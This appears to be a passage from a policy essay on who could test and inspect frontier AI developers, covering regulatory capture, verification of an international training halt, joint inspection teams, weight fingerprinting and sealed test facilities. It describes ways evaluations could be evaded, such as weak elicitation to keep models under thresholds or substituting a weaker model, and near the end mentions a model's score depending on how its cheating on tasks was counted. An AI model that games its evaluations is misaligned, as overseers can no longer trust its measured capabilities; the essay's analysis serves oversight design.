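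Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-interest. The waiting period would hurt whichever company had the strongest model most, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. The government could also use its blocking power against Anthropic. A company seeking only to burden smaller competitors would have little reason to propose either. Lawmakers could reduce the danger of capture by exempting small developers that don't train frontier models, charging fees in proportion to revenue, and letting a public body write the access terms.

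Capture could also happen later, through the testers. A government institute that depended on Anthropic and OpenAI for expertise, staff and computing might hesitate to block them even if it had full legal power to do so. Ministers may also want a powerful model for defence or economic growth. A law that moved all five powers to one government office would create a single point of failure, so it would be safer to let outside evaluators keep publishing their own views, even when they disagree with the government.

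### Who could test under an international halt?

Cotra argues that standards for managing the risk of losing control of AI will eventually have to apply across the whole industry, including internationally. Compliance would be much harder to check under an agreement to halt. If the United States and China agreed to stop training more capable AI models, inspectors would have to establish that known data centres weren't running banned training, that there were no secret data centres, and that nobody was making existing models more dangerous with better tools or further training. Capability tests would mainly help with the last of these. For the other two, inspectors would need records of chips, electricity use and computing jobs.

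The chance of finding a hidden training run depends partly on how often inspectors visit. If they choose 10 of 100 data centres at random each month, they have a 47% chance of visiting a particular one at least once in six months (1 − 0.9⁶). With 20 visits a month, the chance rises to 74%. These figures assume that the inspectors know about all 100 sites and would recognise banned training when they saw it, and neither is certain.

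National institutes could start soonest. Each would test its own country's developers, with legal access to their models, training logs and computing records. A government would find this easier to accept because no foreigner would see its companies' secrets. But the other side would have to trust a tester employed by the government that might be cheating. China would have little reason to rely on CAISI, which has a mission to defend American technology, and the United States would have just as little reason to rely on a Chinese institute.

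An institute could also follow the agreed procedure and still test weakly. If it put little effort into elicitation, its own country's models would appear below the threshold, and the rival state couldn't tell from the published score. The agreement would have to specify token budgets, tools and further training in detail, or let the rival state do its own elicitation.

Joint teams would make such cheating harder. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, set up a shared agency in 1991 that sends inspectors from each country to check nuclear material in the other. A similar AI agency would need staff from both sides at the data centres, with authority to inspect computing records and test the models there. It would also need to confirm that the model it tested was the one in use. Inspectors could do this by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights, which would differ if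 the weights did. This would reveal whether the host had substituted a weaker model for the test, but not whether it was hiding a stronger one elsewhere.

Secrecy would be a serious obstacle. Bucknall and colleagues describe a need for privacy on both sides, and that need would be greater between rival states because the test questions could themselves be dangerous. A cyber test might contain unpublished software flaws that a government wanted to keep for its own use, and a biology test could reveal which steps in making a weapon experts consider hardest. One possible solution is a sealed facility that both sides check. The host would supply the model, the visitors would supply the questions, and only an agreed set of results would leave the facility.

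States would also worry about spies. American officials said in 1999 that US intelligence agents had worked undercover in the United Nations teams inspecting Iraq's weapons. A state could cite that history to justify vetting every inspector, much as OpenAI vets embedded staff. But a state that can reject inspectors can keep out the most capable ones, and its rival might suspect that it was vetting them for that purpose.

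Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has suggested that rival developers check one another. Their engineers train frontier models, so they would know where a banned run might be hidden and what an implausible log looks like. A competitor would also have a strong reason to look hard, unlike a tester who hopes to be invited back. As a small precedent, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 and published the results.

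Policing a halt would require far more access than that. A rival would need to inspect unreleased models, training code and computing records, the things developers most want to hide from competitors. Anthropic normally withholds its architecture even from METR because METR works with other companies, so it is unlikely to show OpenAI the same information. Rivals also have a reason to exaggerate violations, because a false alarm could stop a competitor's work. They might also tacitly agree to overlook each other's violations. A neutral referee who compared their evidence would make both exaggeration and collusion harder.

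If the developers were in different countries, their governments would add to these problems. Beijing could reasonably see an American developer's inspectors as industrial spies, and Washington would see a Chinese developer's inspectors the same way. Rival developers would probably be more useful writing tests for a sealed facility than inspecting each other's data centres. They could supply difficult tasks without seeing the model's weights, and a joint team could run the tests.

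All of these testers could report a violation, but only governments could enforce the halt or leave the agreement. Governments would also have to agree in advance on how to score an ambiguous result. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. If two rival states had to choose a scoring rule after seeing those figures, the state that owned the model would prefer the rule that gave the lower estimate, and its rival would prefer the one that gave the higher estimate.
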